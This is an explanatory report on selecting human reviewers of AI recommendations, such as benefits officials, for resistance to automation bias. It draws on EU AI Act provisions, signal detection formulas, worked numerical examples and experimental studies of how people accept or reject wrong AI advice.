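# Selecting human reviewers of AI decisions for resistance to automation bias

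## What is automation bias, and why select reviewers for resisting it?

A reviewer is a person who can accept, change or reject an AI system's output before or after it takes effect. For example, a benefits officer might check the payments that an AI system recommends. Hospitals, banks and recruiters have reviewers too. Review only works if reviewers catch the system's mistakes, and they often miss them. One cause is what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to let an automated recommendation replace one's own checking. Some people show this bias more than others, so one proposal is that organisations should choose reviewers for their resistance to it.

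The *Human oversight guideline* (2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervision agency (AESIA), describes a benefits office where a system reads families' applications and proposes an amount of aid. An official must then check that amount against what the office knows about the family. In one example, the proposed range does not fit the family's income and needs. An official who approves it anyway makes a commission error, which means following a wrong recommendation.

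Suppose the system also flags applications that need a closer look. One family's file includes a letter they sent about a lost wage, which the system failed to take into account. Because no flag appears, the official never opens the letter, and the family gets too little. This is an omission error, which means missing a problem because the system did not flag it.

Both terms come from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, and particularly from work by Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues on automated decision aids. Mosier and colleagues define automation bias as using "automated cues as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024, *Michael is better than Mehmet*). A heuristic is a mental shortcut. On a strict reading, the bias is the shortcut, and the errors are its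 results. An official who approves everything unread therefore shows the bias even when the system is right and no error reveals it, while one who reads the whole file and still gets the amount wrong has made an ordinary mistake.

People can also rely on a system too little. An official who rejected every recommendation would make no commission errors, but the office would lose any benefit from the system. Resistance to automation bias is therefore only part of what an employer wants from a reviewer.

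People differ in whether they notice bias in an algorithm's output. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach ran an online experiment in which 260 people picked job candidates using scores from a hiring algorithm, which they could edit. Some participants received scores biased against one group of applicants, and when asked directly, about 60% of them had not noticed the bias. Participants with a more negative attitude toward the applicants were more likely to miss it. Still, as a group, people who received biased scores made more changes to them than people who received unbiased scores, so noticing bias is not quite the same as correcting it.

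So people respond differently to the same faulty advice. But one session cannot show whether the 40% are better reviewers or were just paying more attention at the time. Selection works only if the difference lasts and an employer can detect it in advance.

### Three ways to select

The simplest form of the proposal is to screen applicants when hiring. The benefits office gives every applicant a test, perhaps a personality questionnaire or a measure of reasoning, and turns away those whose scores suggest they would accept wrong advice. The office knows little else about the applicants, so its decision depends heavily on the test.

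An office can also choose reviewers from its existing staff. For example, if forty officials handle benefits claims and only ten are needed to review the AI system's output, the manager has to pick the ten. The manager could use a test, but could also look up records such as how each official's past decisions fared on appeal. Officials who are not chosen keep their jobs, so a wrong choice does less harm, though they still lose out if the reviewing posts pay better.

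The third form is assignment, in which everyone stays a reviewer and the office decides who sees which cases. For example, one official gets the self-employed applicants and another gets the disability claims. This makes sense only if different officials are weakest on different kinds of cases. If the same officials are weakest on every kind, the office is back to choosing who should review at all.

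The idea has some support among legal scholars. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) list testing people's susceptibility to bias before selecting them for a role as a common measure against bias, along with training and more diverse teams. They point out that the organisation using the AI system controls all of these. However, their list concerns bias in general and relies on work about implicit racial and gender bias in American courts. They say automation bias is mainly about where people direct their attention, so a measure that helps with prejudice may not help with automation bias.

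### What a selection test has to predict

The value of selecting reviewers by test depends on how well their scores predict their job performance. This is usually measured by the correlation, a number between −1 and 1. In an invented example, five officials fill in a questionnaire meant to measure resistance to automation bias. Each later reviews a batch of cases containing ten wrong recommendations.

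| Official | Questionnaire score | Wrong recommendations caught, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 8 |
| D | 8 | 5 |
| E | 10 | 7 |

The average in both columns is 6. For each official, take the distance from the average on the questionnaire and multiply it by the distance from the average on the job. Official B is 2 below on one and 2 below on the other, which gives +4. Official D is 2 above and 1 below, which gives −2. Official E gives +4, and A and C give nothing because each sits exactly at one of the averages. The total is 6. Had the catches risen in step with the scores (4, 5, 6, 7, 8), the total would have been 20, the largest that numbers with this spread allow. The correlation is 6 divided by 20, or 0.3. In symbols, with x for the questionnaire, y for the job and a bar for an average:

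r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

A correlation of 1 means that the points lie on a rising straight line, 0 means that the two columns have no straight-line relation, and a negative number means that high scores tend to go with poor performance. The table shows what a correlation of 0.3 looks like. The top scorer caught only one more than the bottom scorer, and the best reviewer of the five had a middling score.

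Five people are too few to conclude anything from. In a large group where both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.3 means that about 60 of every 100 people in the top half on the test are also in the top half on the job, compared with 50 by chance. At a correlation of 0.1, the figure is 53.

Predictive validity is the correlation between a score on a selection test and later performance on the job. Employers need this measure because they have to choose a recruit before seeing the work. It is much easier to show that a questionnaire correlates with another questionnaire, such as one about how far people trust AI, but the benefits office can't tell from that result how many wrong payments its new recruit will stop.

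The Implicit Association Test, a widely known measure of unconscious bias, is a cautionary precedent for testing automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier note that psychologists still dispute how well it predicts what people do. They leave open whether a standard test for automation bias will ever become available. They also observe that a single decision will rarely show that automation bias was at work. A usable test would therefore need a fair number of decisions from each person, which would take time.

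### What the EU AI Act asks for

The question is now practical because European law uses the term "automation bias". The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, sets its heaviest duties for high-risk systems. These include systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as decisions about essential public benefits. The Act splits the duties between the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, who uses it, which in the example is the benefits office.

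Among other things, Article 14 requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them "remain aware" of the possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much, which the Act calls "automation bias". Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier provision in EU law that names a cognitive bias. On its face, the duty is fairly weak, because it concerns only awareness. They see a considerable risk that providers will just put a notice in the manual, and argue that Article 14 should instead require measures that make the bias less likely.

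Under Article 26(2), deployers must give oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The provision does not mention automation bias. On an ordinary reading, competence means that the official knows the benefit rules well enough to see that an amount is wrong. Training means that someone has taught her how the system works and where it tends to fail, and authority means that she may overturn a recommendation. Support would cover things like enough time per case.

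None of these words requires a test of personality or any other trait. An employer could reasonably argue that someone who approves wrong recommendations lacks competence, but that argument supports testing how people review at least as well as it supports a questionnaire about their traits. Article 26(3) adds that the duty leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. The AI Act therefore allows a benefits office to screen reviewers by traits but does not require it to. Any such screening must also comply with employment discrimination law.

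In the summer of 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties, including Articles 14 and 26, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. For AI in products that fall under EU safety legislation, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already in use before those dates are largely exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, such as benefits offices, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

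The Digital Omnibus left the wording of Article 14(4)(b) and Article 26(2) unchanged, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms, but it weakened Article 4, on AI literacy. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as best they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. They must now take measures to support the development of that literacy, but they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. Article 4 already applies, and it covers all AI systems, not just high-risk ones. The change leaves Article 26(2) as the main rule on the qualifications an individual reviewer must have.

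There is little official guidance so far on who may serve as a reviewer. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, announced in IDPC's *Draft European Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), cover which systems count as high-risk. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), the Commission confirms in them that having a human in the process does not change the classification, so the benefits office cannot avoid the duties by pointing to its reviewer. Under the amended Article 96, the Commission's guidelines on applying the Act are also to cover Article 26, and that guidance would be the natural place to explain what "competence" means.

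A European standard on human oversight is also in preparation. DIN, the German standards body, published the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), in August and took comments until 7 October. The draft has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. The only clause with reviewers' competency in its heading is in the part on remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where the AI Act already requires two competent people to confirm a match separately. DIN says the standard is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, so the testing clause is probably more about testing a system with its users than vetting an employer's staff.

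AESIA comes closest to testing the person. In its guide, it proposes a "forced error" mode, in which the system is set to produce some wrong outputs in a test environment and the deployer observes how the future reviewers respond. In the benefits example, the official has to spot the unsuitable amount, mark it as wrong and enter the right one. AESIA also asks for training followed by an evaluation of what people learned, but it proposes no test of traits.

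### Fitting the person or fitting the job

The proposal relates to an old division in ergonomics, the study of people at work. One tradition fits the person to the job by finding out what the work demands, then selecting and training people who can meet those demands. Aptitude tests for pilots and a US Air Force review of aptitudes belong to this tradition. The other tradition fits the job to the person. During the Second World War, American bomber pilots kept retracting the landing gear after touchdown when they meant to retract the flaps, because the two controls looked and felt alike. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis gave the controls different shapes, so no one had to find pilots who were less easily confused. The causes of automation bias that Laux and Ruschemeier list from the psychological literature involve both the person and the job. They include lasting traits such as conscientiousness,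 as well as tiredness, training, accountability for the outcome, interface design, workload, task complexity and the social environment. A trait test at the hiring stage addresses only the lasting traits.

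## What should a good reviewer of AI decisions be able to do?

Suppose the benefits office tests its candidates by showing them ten wrong recommendations and counting how many each person rejects. A candidate who rejects everything, right or wrong, would get a perfect score. A useful test therefore has to include both right and wrong recommendations. This also applies to AESIA's "forced error" mode.

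### Discrimination and acceptance tendency

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to people who oversee AI. The theory distinguishes between how well a reviewer can tell right advice from wrong and how readily the reviewer accepts advice. The hit rate (HR) is the share of the AI's right advice that the reviewer accepts, and the false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of its wrong advice that the reviewer accepts. Both rates are 0 for a reviewer who rejects all advice and 1 for a reviewer who accepts all of it, and neither reviewer is telling right advice from wrong.

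In this theory, each recommendation leaves the reviewer with an impression of how sound it is. Right recommendations look sounder on average, but impressions vary, and some wrong recommendations look sound too. If the impressions of right and wrong recommendations follow two bell curves of the same width, discrimination (d′) is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. The reviewer accepts any recommendation that looks sounder than some cutoff, and the position of that cutoff (c) describes the reviewer's acceptance tendency. It is 0 when the cutoff is halfway between the peaks, negative for someone who accepts readily and positive for someone who tends to reject.

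Both numbers follow from the two rates. With z for the function that turns a proportion into a distance on the bell curve:

d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)

c = −½ [z(HR) + z(FAR)]

An official who accepts 80% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice has a d′ of about 1.37 and a c of about −0.16. A colleague who accepts 70% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice has the same d′ but a c of about +0.16. The colleague makes fewer commission errors, so she would rank higher on a test of resistance. But she is no better at telling right advice from wrong (the same d′) and only needs more convincing before she accepts any advice (the higher c).

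Discrimination also depends on what the reviewer gets to see. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists access to the relevant cues and the ability to detect them as separate conditions. For example, no official can use the letter about the lost wage if it isn't in the file.

### How accurate are the reviewer and the AI together?

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give a formula for the accuracy of a person who receives AI advice. (Their main interest is a different procedure, which combines independent human and AI judgments.) It applies to decisions with two possible answers, such as whether a family qualifies for aid. Let pH be the share of cases the person gets right alone and pA the share the AI gets right alone. Then the share of correct final decisions is:

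P = pH·pA + pH(1 − pA)(1 − FAR) + (1 − pH)·pA·HR

The first term covers cases that both the person and the AI get right. The second covers cases where only the person is right and they reject the AI's advice, and the third covers cases where only the AI is right and the person accepts its advice.

The formula assumes that the person's mistakes are independent of the AI's and that the person never changes an answer the AI agrees with. HR and FAR therefore cover only the cases where the two disagree, and when both are wrong, the error always goes uncorrected.

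Suppose an official working alone is right 70% of the time and an AI system is right 90% of the time. In 1,000 cases, both are right in 630, only the official in 70, only the AI in 270, and neither in 30. In the 340 cases where only one is right, the outcome depends on the official. The table shows the results for different kinds of reviewer, and for a weaker system that is right only 60% of the time.

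| Reviewer (right 70% of the time alone) | HR | FAR | Accuracy with a 90% AI | Accuracy with a 60% AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 1 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.600 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Fairly good discrimination | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.895 | 0.760 |
| Same discrimination, more cautious | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.875 | 0.770 |
| Better discrimination | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.922 | 0.778 |

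With the 90% system, the fairly good reviewer does slightly worse than someone who approves everything unread, because she catches 49 of the AI's errors but overrules it 54 times when it is right. With the 60% system, she easily beats both extremes. A reviewer with these rates breaks even when the system is right about 89% of the time. Above that, her checking lowers accuracy.

The two officials with equal discrimination swap places as well. The readier one is better with the strong system and the cautious one with the weak system. In signal detection theory, the cutoff that gives the highest accuracy is:

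c = (1/d′) · ln[ pH(1 − pA) / ((1 − pH)pA) ]

The fraction compares how often only the person is right with how often only the AI is right. For these two officials, the best c with the 90% system is about −0.99, which means accepting 95% of right advice and 62% of wrong advice. This gives an accuracy of 0.914, well above what either of them achieves, even though it looks like severe automation bias. With the 60% system, the best c is about +0.32. Better discrimination helps with both systems, but the best c depends on the system, so an office that picks cautious people for a poor system may have the wrong people, or at least people with the wrong habits, after an upgrade.

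Assuming that human and AI errors are independent makes human checking look better than it is. In the ten datasets Berger and colleagues analysed, which include skin cancer diagnosis and spotting fake videos, the AI was right 77% of the time. Their figures imply that people working alone were right in about 73% of the cases the AI got right, but in only about 57% of the cases it got wrong. Hard cases tend to be hard for both people and the AI, so a reviewer can catch fewer of the AI's errors than the formula suggests.

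### When one mistake costs more than the other

The formula treats all mistakes alike, but a benefits office may consider some worse than others. If the system wrongly recommends stopping a payment and the official agrees, a family may be unable to pay its rent. If the official wrongly overrules a correct recommendation to stop, the office pays too much until the next review.

Of the two equally discriminating officials, the one readier to accept the 90% system's answers lets 21 catchable errors through in every 1,000 cases and wrongly overrules the AI 54 times. The cautious one lets 14 through and wrongly overrules it 81 times. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the readier official is the better choice. The cautious one becomes the better choice once a wrong acceptance is about four times as harmful as a wrong rejection. The formula for the best cutoff accounts for this difference when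 its numerator is multiplied by the ratio of the two harms. At a ratio of five, the best c moves from −0.99 to about +0.19.

So an office can't say how cautious its reviewers should be until it has estimated, at least roughly, how serious each of the two mistakes is. It also can't tell from overall accuracy which mistake a reviewer tends to make. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, and others had different kinds of help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence before they said a theme was present.

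Their cutoff concerns the theme itself, so it is closely related to acceptance tendency but not the same. Two of their findings still matter for selection. People who knew more about the task detected themes better, but their knowledge had no effect on where they set the cutoff. The cutoff also changed with the screen's design, so a candidate who is cautious on one system may not be cautious on another.

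### Do reviewers accept too much or too little?

In the datasets of Berger and colleagues, people wrongly rejected the AI's answer more often than they wrongly accepted it, contrary to what the worry about automation bias suggests. When they disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time if it was wrong. By the researchers' figures, people lost about 140 correct answers per 1,000 decisions by keeping their own view and about 26 by switching to the AI's.

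Most of these people had given their own answer before they saw the advice, which may have made them more inclined to defend it. An official who opens a file with the AI's amount already filled in has no earlier answer to defend. But professionals underuse AI too. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight.

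Some people reject advice because of how accepting it would look to others. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), the AI was right 85% of the time, no worker was more accurate on their own, and every worker improved with its help. They improved less when others could see how much they relied on it, and a quarter of those who would otherwise have beaten the AI's accuracy failed to do so. Candidates are also watched during a selection test, so they may well seem more resistant to AI advice in the test than they will be on the job.

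An experiment with Greek teachers shows that the direction of an error matters too. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 teachers a piece of student work with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10 and asked what mark it deserved. The proposed mark was always wrong. It was too harsh for some teachers, who saw work that deserved an 8, and too generous for others, who saw work that deserved a 2. All of them had a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the mark came from either a human colleague or an AI grader.

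The teachers corrected overly harsh marks less when the marks supposedly came from an AI rather than a colleague. With a colleague as the supposed source, the teachers' own marks ended up 1.39 points from the fair one on average. With an AI, the distance was about 0.30 points larger after statistical adjustment, an increase of 22%. For lenient marks, the supposed source made no statistically significant difference.

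This is evidence that teachers intervene too little, at least against harsh marks. Every proposed mark was wrong, so the experiment has no hit rate and can't show whether teachers who think they are overseeing an AI also overturn correct marks. It suggests that a single number for acceptance tendency is too simple. In the benefits office, an official might readily correct an AI's overpayments but let its underpayments stand.

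The label had a clear effect on harsh marks among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Among the other teachers, the effect was small and not statistically significant. An employer might easily have preferred some of the more deferential groups as reviewers. However, Goulas and colleagues warn that the differences between groups are uncertain, and each teacher marked only one exercise, so an employer can't use the results to rank individuals. The task was also unusually easy, because the list of correct answers made the fair mark almost obvious. Real grading is more ambiguous, and the researchers leave open whether that would make teachers defer more or less.

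### Three things a test could measure

An office could test its candidates' skill without AI (pH in the formula), their performance with AI (P), or the effect of assistance (P minus pH). These tests can lead to different choices. Here are three invented candidates working with a system that is right 80% of the time.

| Candidate | Skill without AI | HR | FAR | Assisted performance | Effect of assistance |
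|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.85 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.852 | +0.002 |
| Bruno | 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.808 | +0.208 |
| Carla | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.880 | +0.130 |

Ana knows the benefit rules best but rarely takes the AI's advice, so it barely improves her decisions. Bruno benefits most from the AI because he had the most room to improve. Carla is the most accurate with the AI, although she neither knows the rules best nor benefits most from it. If the office hired whoever benefited most from the AI, it would hire Bruno and get the least accurate decisions of the three.

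The effect of assistance is more useful for deciding whether to introduce a system than for choosing people, and it depends heavily on the system. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a regularly updated pooled analysis of experiments on people working with AI, found that the strongest predictor of whether AI helped was whether the AI or the person did better alone. People with AI clearly outperformed people without it when the AI was stronger, but not when the person was.

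Skill without AI is the simplest to measure, but the evidence is mixed on how much the office would lose by testing only that. In five studies that tested the same people with and without AI advice, Berger and colleagues found that accuracy without advice strongly predicted accuracy with it. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) used data on 667 people and found that the ability to work with AI is distinct from the ability to solve problems alone. People who were better at working out what others think and know did better with AI, but no better on their own. However, these participants could steer the AI's answers. An official who can only approve or reject an amount has less use for the skill of working out what others think and know, so unaided accuracy is probably a better guide for review than for open-ended work with a chatbot.

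Assisted performance is closest to what the office wants, but it can reward a candidate who adds nothing. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, a candidate who approves everything scores 0.90 and beats the fairly good reviewer in the earlier table. The office would then pay a salary for the same results it would get with no reviewer. An office that tests assisted performance should therefore compare each candidate's score with the AI's accuracy on its own, and also look at HR and FAR.

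### Studies disagree on what counts as overreliance

Much of the research on who resists wrong advice measures "overreliance", and researchers use the word for different things. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found three rival definitions. Ten studies used what the review calls the traditional view, which looks only at the advice and the final answer. Another ten used the "appropriateness" view, which also considers the person's first answer and counts only cases where it differed from the advice. The remaining two used the "dominance" view, which asks whether the technology's influence helped or harmed. The same decision can get three different labels:

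| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |

The choice can change a reviewer's score a lot. The official who is right 70% of the time alone and has a FAR of 0.3 gives in to 30% of the wrong advice she disagrees with, which is what the appropriateness view counts. On the traditional view, she overrelies on 51% of all wrong advice, because that figure includes cases where she made the same mistake herself. If her unaided accuracy were only 50%, the traditional figure would rise to 65%, even if she treated advice the same way. A trait that predicts traditional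 overreliance may therefore just predict being bad at the task.

Other measures leave out whether the advice was right. The agreement rate is how often the final answer matches the AI's. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that it can't separate people who relied on the AI from people who reached the same answer themselves. The switch fraction is how often people change their answer to the AI's. For numerical answers, researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the AI's figure. If an official first thinks a family is owed €400, sees the AI's figure of €600 and settles on €550, she has moved three quarters of the way, so the weight is 0.75 whatever the family was actually owed.

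The research is also uneven. Of the 22 studies reviewed by Raees and Papangelis, 13 measured over-reliance specifically but only 8 measured under-reliance, and 20 used lay people or crowd workers rather than people who do the job for a living.

All of these measures are harder to apply when the AI writes text. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people working with a language model often don't accept or reject its output at a single moment, and that the output can be partly right. If an official asks a chatbot to draft a decision letter, then keeps the draft's reasoning but changes the amount, it isn't obvious how to count that letter in an HR or a FAR.

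## Do personality, attitudes or mental abilities predict who accepts wrong AI advice?

Researchers have given many questionnaires and ability tests to people who work with AI or older kinds of automation. Most of these studies measured outcomes such as how often people chose to use an AI system or how well they did in a flight simulator, rather than whether they accepted wrong advice. An office that picked the test with the highest correlation could therefore select reviewers for something other than resistance to wrong advice.

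### Attitudes towards AI

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on attitudes. In the study, 2,784 online workers in the United States checked figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Each screen showed a table of greenhouse gas emissions and a value from it, such as 533 tonnes for a company's indirect emissions in 2020, and the worker marked the value as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written all the "AI" answers, so they knew which were wrong. Everyone saw ten tables. Only the last seven counted towards the results, and four of those had a wrong value.

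A week before the task, some of the workers had answered six questions about their attitudes towards AI and automation in a survey that appeared unrelated to it. Only 1,230 of the 3,187 people who completed the survey came back to check the tables, and the researchers filled the remaining places with people who had not taken it. The findings on attitudes therefore rest on fewer than half of the participants.

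The more sceptical half accepted fewer wrong values and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct values. It is therefore unclear whether sceptics are better at telling right advice from wrong or just reject more advice.

*Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), the doctoral thesis of the study's first author, Beck, gives the sizes of these differences from an earlier version of the analysis. It compares the favourable half with the sceptical half after adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity, time spent and the experimental conditions. The favourable half's log-odds were 0.323 higher for accepting wrong values, 0.117 lower for rejecting right ones and 0.121 lower for accuracy.

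To turn log-odds into percentages, one needs a starting point. Suppose the sceptics accept 65% of right values and 30% of wrong ones, which roughly fits the study's overall accuracy of about 67%. Beck's coefficients then give the following picture:

| Half of the sample | Right values accepted (HR) | Wrong values accepted (FAR) | d′ | c | Accuracy with 4 of 7 values wrong | Accuracy with 1 of 10 values wrong |
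|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.91 | +0.07 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Favourable | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.78 | −0.07 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

On these figures, the sceptics are both more cautious and slightly better at telling right values from wrong. Most of their three-point lead in accuracy comes from this better discrimination, because a difference in caution alone would produce a lead of less than one percentage point. The difference in discrimination is a little over two standard errors if the two estimates are independent, so chance is an unlikely explanation but not ruled out.

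The last column matters more to an employer. More than half of the scored values in the experiment were wrong, so anyone who rejected a lot had an advantage. If both groups kept the same habits with a better system, the favourable half would become more accurate than the sceptics once the system was right about 73% of the time, although both would then do worse than someone who accepted everything. This is only a rough guide, because people would probably change their habits as errors became rarer. But the finding that sceptics are more accurate comes from a task with an unusually bad AI, so it may not hold for the benefits office if its AI is good.

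Beck and colleagues don't report how much of the variation between people is explained by attitudes, but the thesis allows a rough estimate. The two halves differ by about three percentage points in accuracy, while an individual's accuracy typically differs from the model's prediction by 15 points. This implies a correlation of about 0.1, so attitudes explain around 1% of the variance in accuracy. For accepting wrong values, the correlation is nearer 0.15, so they explain about 2%.

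These figures are probably somewhat too low. Each person's score was based on only four wrong values, so luck affected it a lot, and splitting people into two halves discards information about how sceptical each person was. The relation with a reviewer's record over hundreds of cases could well be stronger.

Beck and colleagues call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic factors. The table in Beck's thesis doesn't really support this. For accuracy, the coefficients for time spent on the task and for one comparison between ethnic groups are more than twice as large as the one for attitudes. People who never took the survey performed about as badly as the favourable half, which is also hard to explain, because one would expect an unscreened group to fall somewhere between the sceptical and favourable halves. They may have liked AI more than the people who took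 the survey, or differed in some other way that nobody measured.

A job applicant would also answer such a survey differently. The workers in the study had no reason to hide their views of AI, because they didn't know the survey was connected to the task. Someone applying to review AI decisions would realise that the employer wants a sceptic, or assume it wants an enthusiast, and answer accordingly.

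The researchers also varied the task. Half of the workers had to type in the correct value whenever they marked one as wrong. These workers marked fewer values as wrong, so they accepted more of the AI's errors but also rejected fewer correct values. Averaged over the other conditions, the typing requirement reduced corrections by about as much as a favourable attitude did. Workers with this requirement were 68% accurate, against 66% for the others, though the difference disappeared in the regression. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of workers had no consistent effect, and it made no difference whether the first three values were all correct or all wrong.

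The kind of error mattered far more than any of this. Workers caught 82% of simple misspellings of a number and about 77% of values taken from the wrong cell. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules, so scepticism is of limited use to a reviewer who doesn't know those rules.

### Trust in AI and beliefs about automation

Attitudes to AI seem to be a better predictor of whether people choose to use it than of how far they rely on its advice. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), a study of when people choose to use AI on a task, people who were more optimistic about AI used it more (standardised coefficient 0.26). In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), participants working on event planning could request advice from an AI. Those who thought more highly of AI's capabilities requested advice more often,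 but participants' attitudes and demographics were largely unrelated to how far they relied on the advice they received. The one exception was that people who used AI more often in daily life relied more on its advice (correlation 0.16).

A reviewer at the benefits office can't choose whether to consult the AI, because the recommendation is already in the file. If attitudes mostly affect whether people consult the AI, they will be less useful for choosing reviewers than these studies of use suggest. The evidence is divided, though, because Beck and colleagues did find that attitudes were related to acceptance itself. The findings may differ because of the tasks, since there is a correct emissions figure but no single correct plan for an event.

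One questionnaire about trust in automation, which predates current AI systems, measures the perfect automation schema, a set of beliefs about how machines behave. People with high expectations agree that automated systems work perfectly, and people who think in all-or-nothing terms agree that a system that makes one error is broken. Brady, Shermadou and colleagues (2020) pooled the available studies in *An Investigation of Aptitude Requirements for Human Operators in Human-Automation Interaction*, a report for the US Air Force Research Laboratory. High expectations had a moderate correlation with trust, and all-or-nothing thinking had almost none. A single research group had carried out all the studies behind these estimates, which also measured trust with a questionnaire. Someone who expects machines to work well will naturally report trusting them, but that doesn't show which recommendations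 they would approve.

Complacency is closer to what an employer wants to know about. In this research, it means failing to check a system because it seems to be working. Brady and colleagues wanted to estimate how personality relates to complacency but found too few studies that had measured it in comparable ways.

All-or-nothing thinking could still matter for reviewing. One study that Brady and colleagues describe found that people who scored high on it trusted a system more at first and lost trust faster after it made errors. Such a reviewer might approve too much in the first month and reject too much in the second. A test on the day of hiring would detect only the tendency to approve too much.

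### People who enjoy thinking

Need for cognition is a questionnaire measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. People who score high should mind checking a recommendation less, so they may be less likely to accept wrong advice. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) cites four earlier studies in which people with a higher need for cognition relied less on incorrect AI recommendations.

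The newer evidence is mostly consistent with this. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people took an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles where the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. For example, a pen and a notebook cost €2.20 together, and the notebook costs €2 more than the pen. Many people think that the pen costs 20 cents, but it costs 10. Participants could consult an AI assistant, and did so more than half the time, but the assistant gave wrong answers to some of the puzzles.

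PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender study finds* describes Shaw and Nave's research on "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. People who trusted AI more, had a lower need for cognition or had lower fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) surrendered more. Participants solved about 46% of the puzzles without the AI, 71% when it gave a correct answer and about 31% when it gave a wrong one. Time pressure, payment for correct answers and feedback changed accuracy, but wrong AI answers still reduced it.

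Some of this relation may just reflect skill at puzzles, since people who enjoy thinking and people with high fluid intelligence tend to be good at them. A person who can work out that the pen costs 10 cents will reject an AI answer of 20 cents even if she gives the AI no special scrutiny. This is the problem with the traditional definition of overreliance, which counts it as reliance when a person and the AI make the same mistake. If the relation comes mostly from skill at the task, the benefits office would do better to test whether applicants for the reviewer job can calculate a family's aid.

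The Cognitive Reflection Test was also the task in these experiments, so they don't show that an employer could use applicants' scores on the puzzles to predict how they would review something else.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser before giving a final answer. The adviser was usually an AI system, which argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. People with a high need for cognition were the best at resisting persuasion. This doesn't show that they were the best at resisting wrong advice, because the assistants often argued for the right answer, and people who are hard to persuade may simply be less likely to accept any advice, right or wrong. The questionnaires also came at the end of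 the experiment, so spending half an hour disagreeing with a chatbot may have made people more inclined to say that they like to think for themselves.

Feedback made a large difference in the same experiments. When people learned after each conversation whether their answer was right, they went along with the helpful AI, which was always right, 67% of the time and with the unhelpful one, which was always wrong, 21% of the time. Without this feedback, they went along with the helpful AI 38% of the time and with the unhelpful one 48% of the time. Most benefits officials get no such feedback unless a family appeals.

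In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, need for cognition (how much a person enjoys thinking) had no significant relation with how often people used AI (coefficient −0.07, p = 0.50). This doesn't contradict the other studies, because using AI is different from accepting its errors. But an employer can't assume that people who like thinking will rely on AI less in general.

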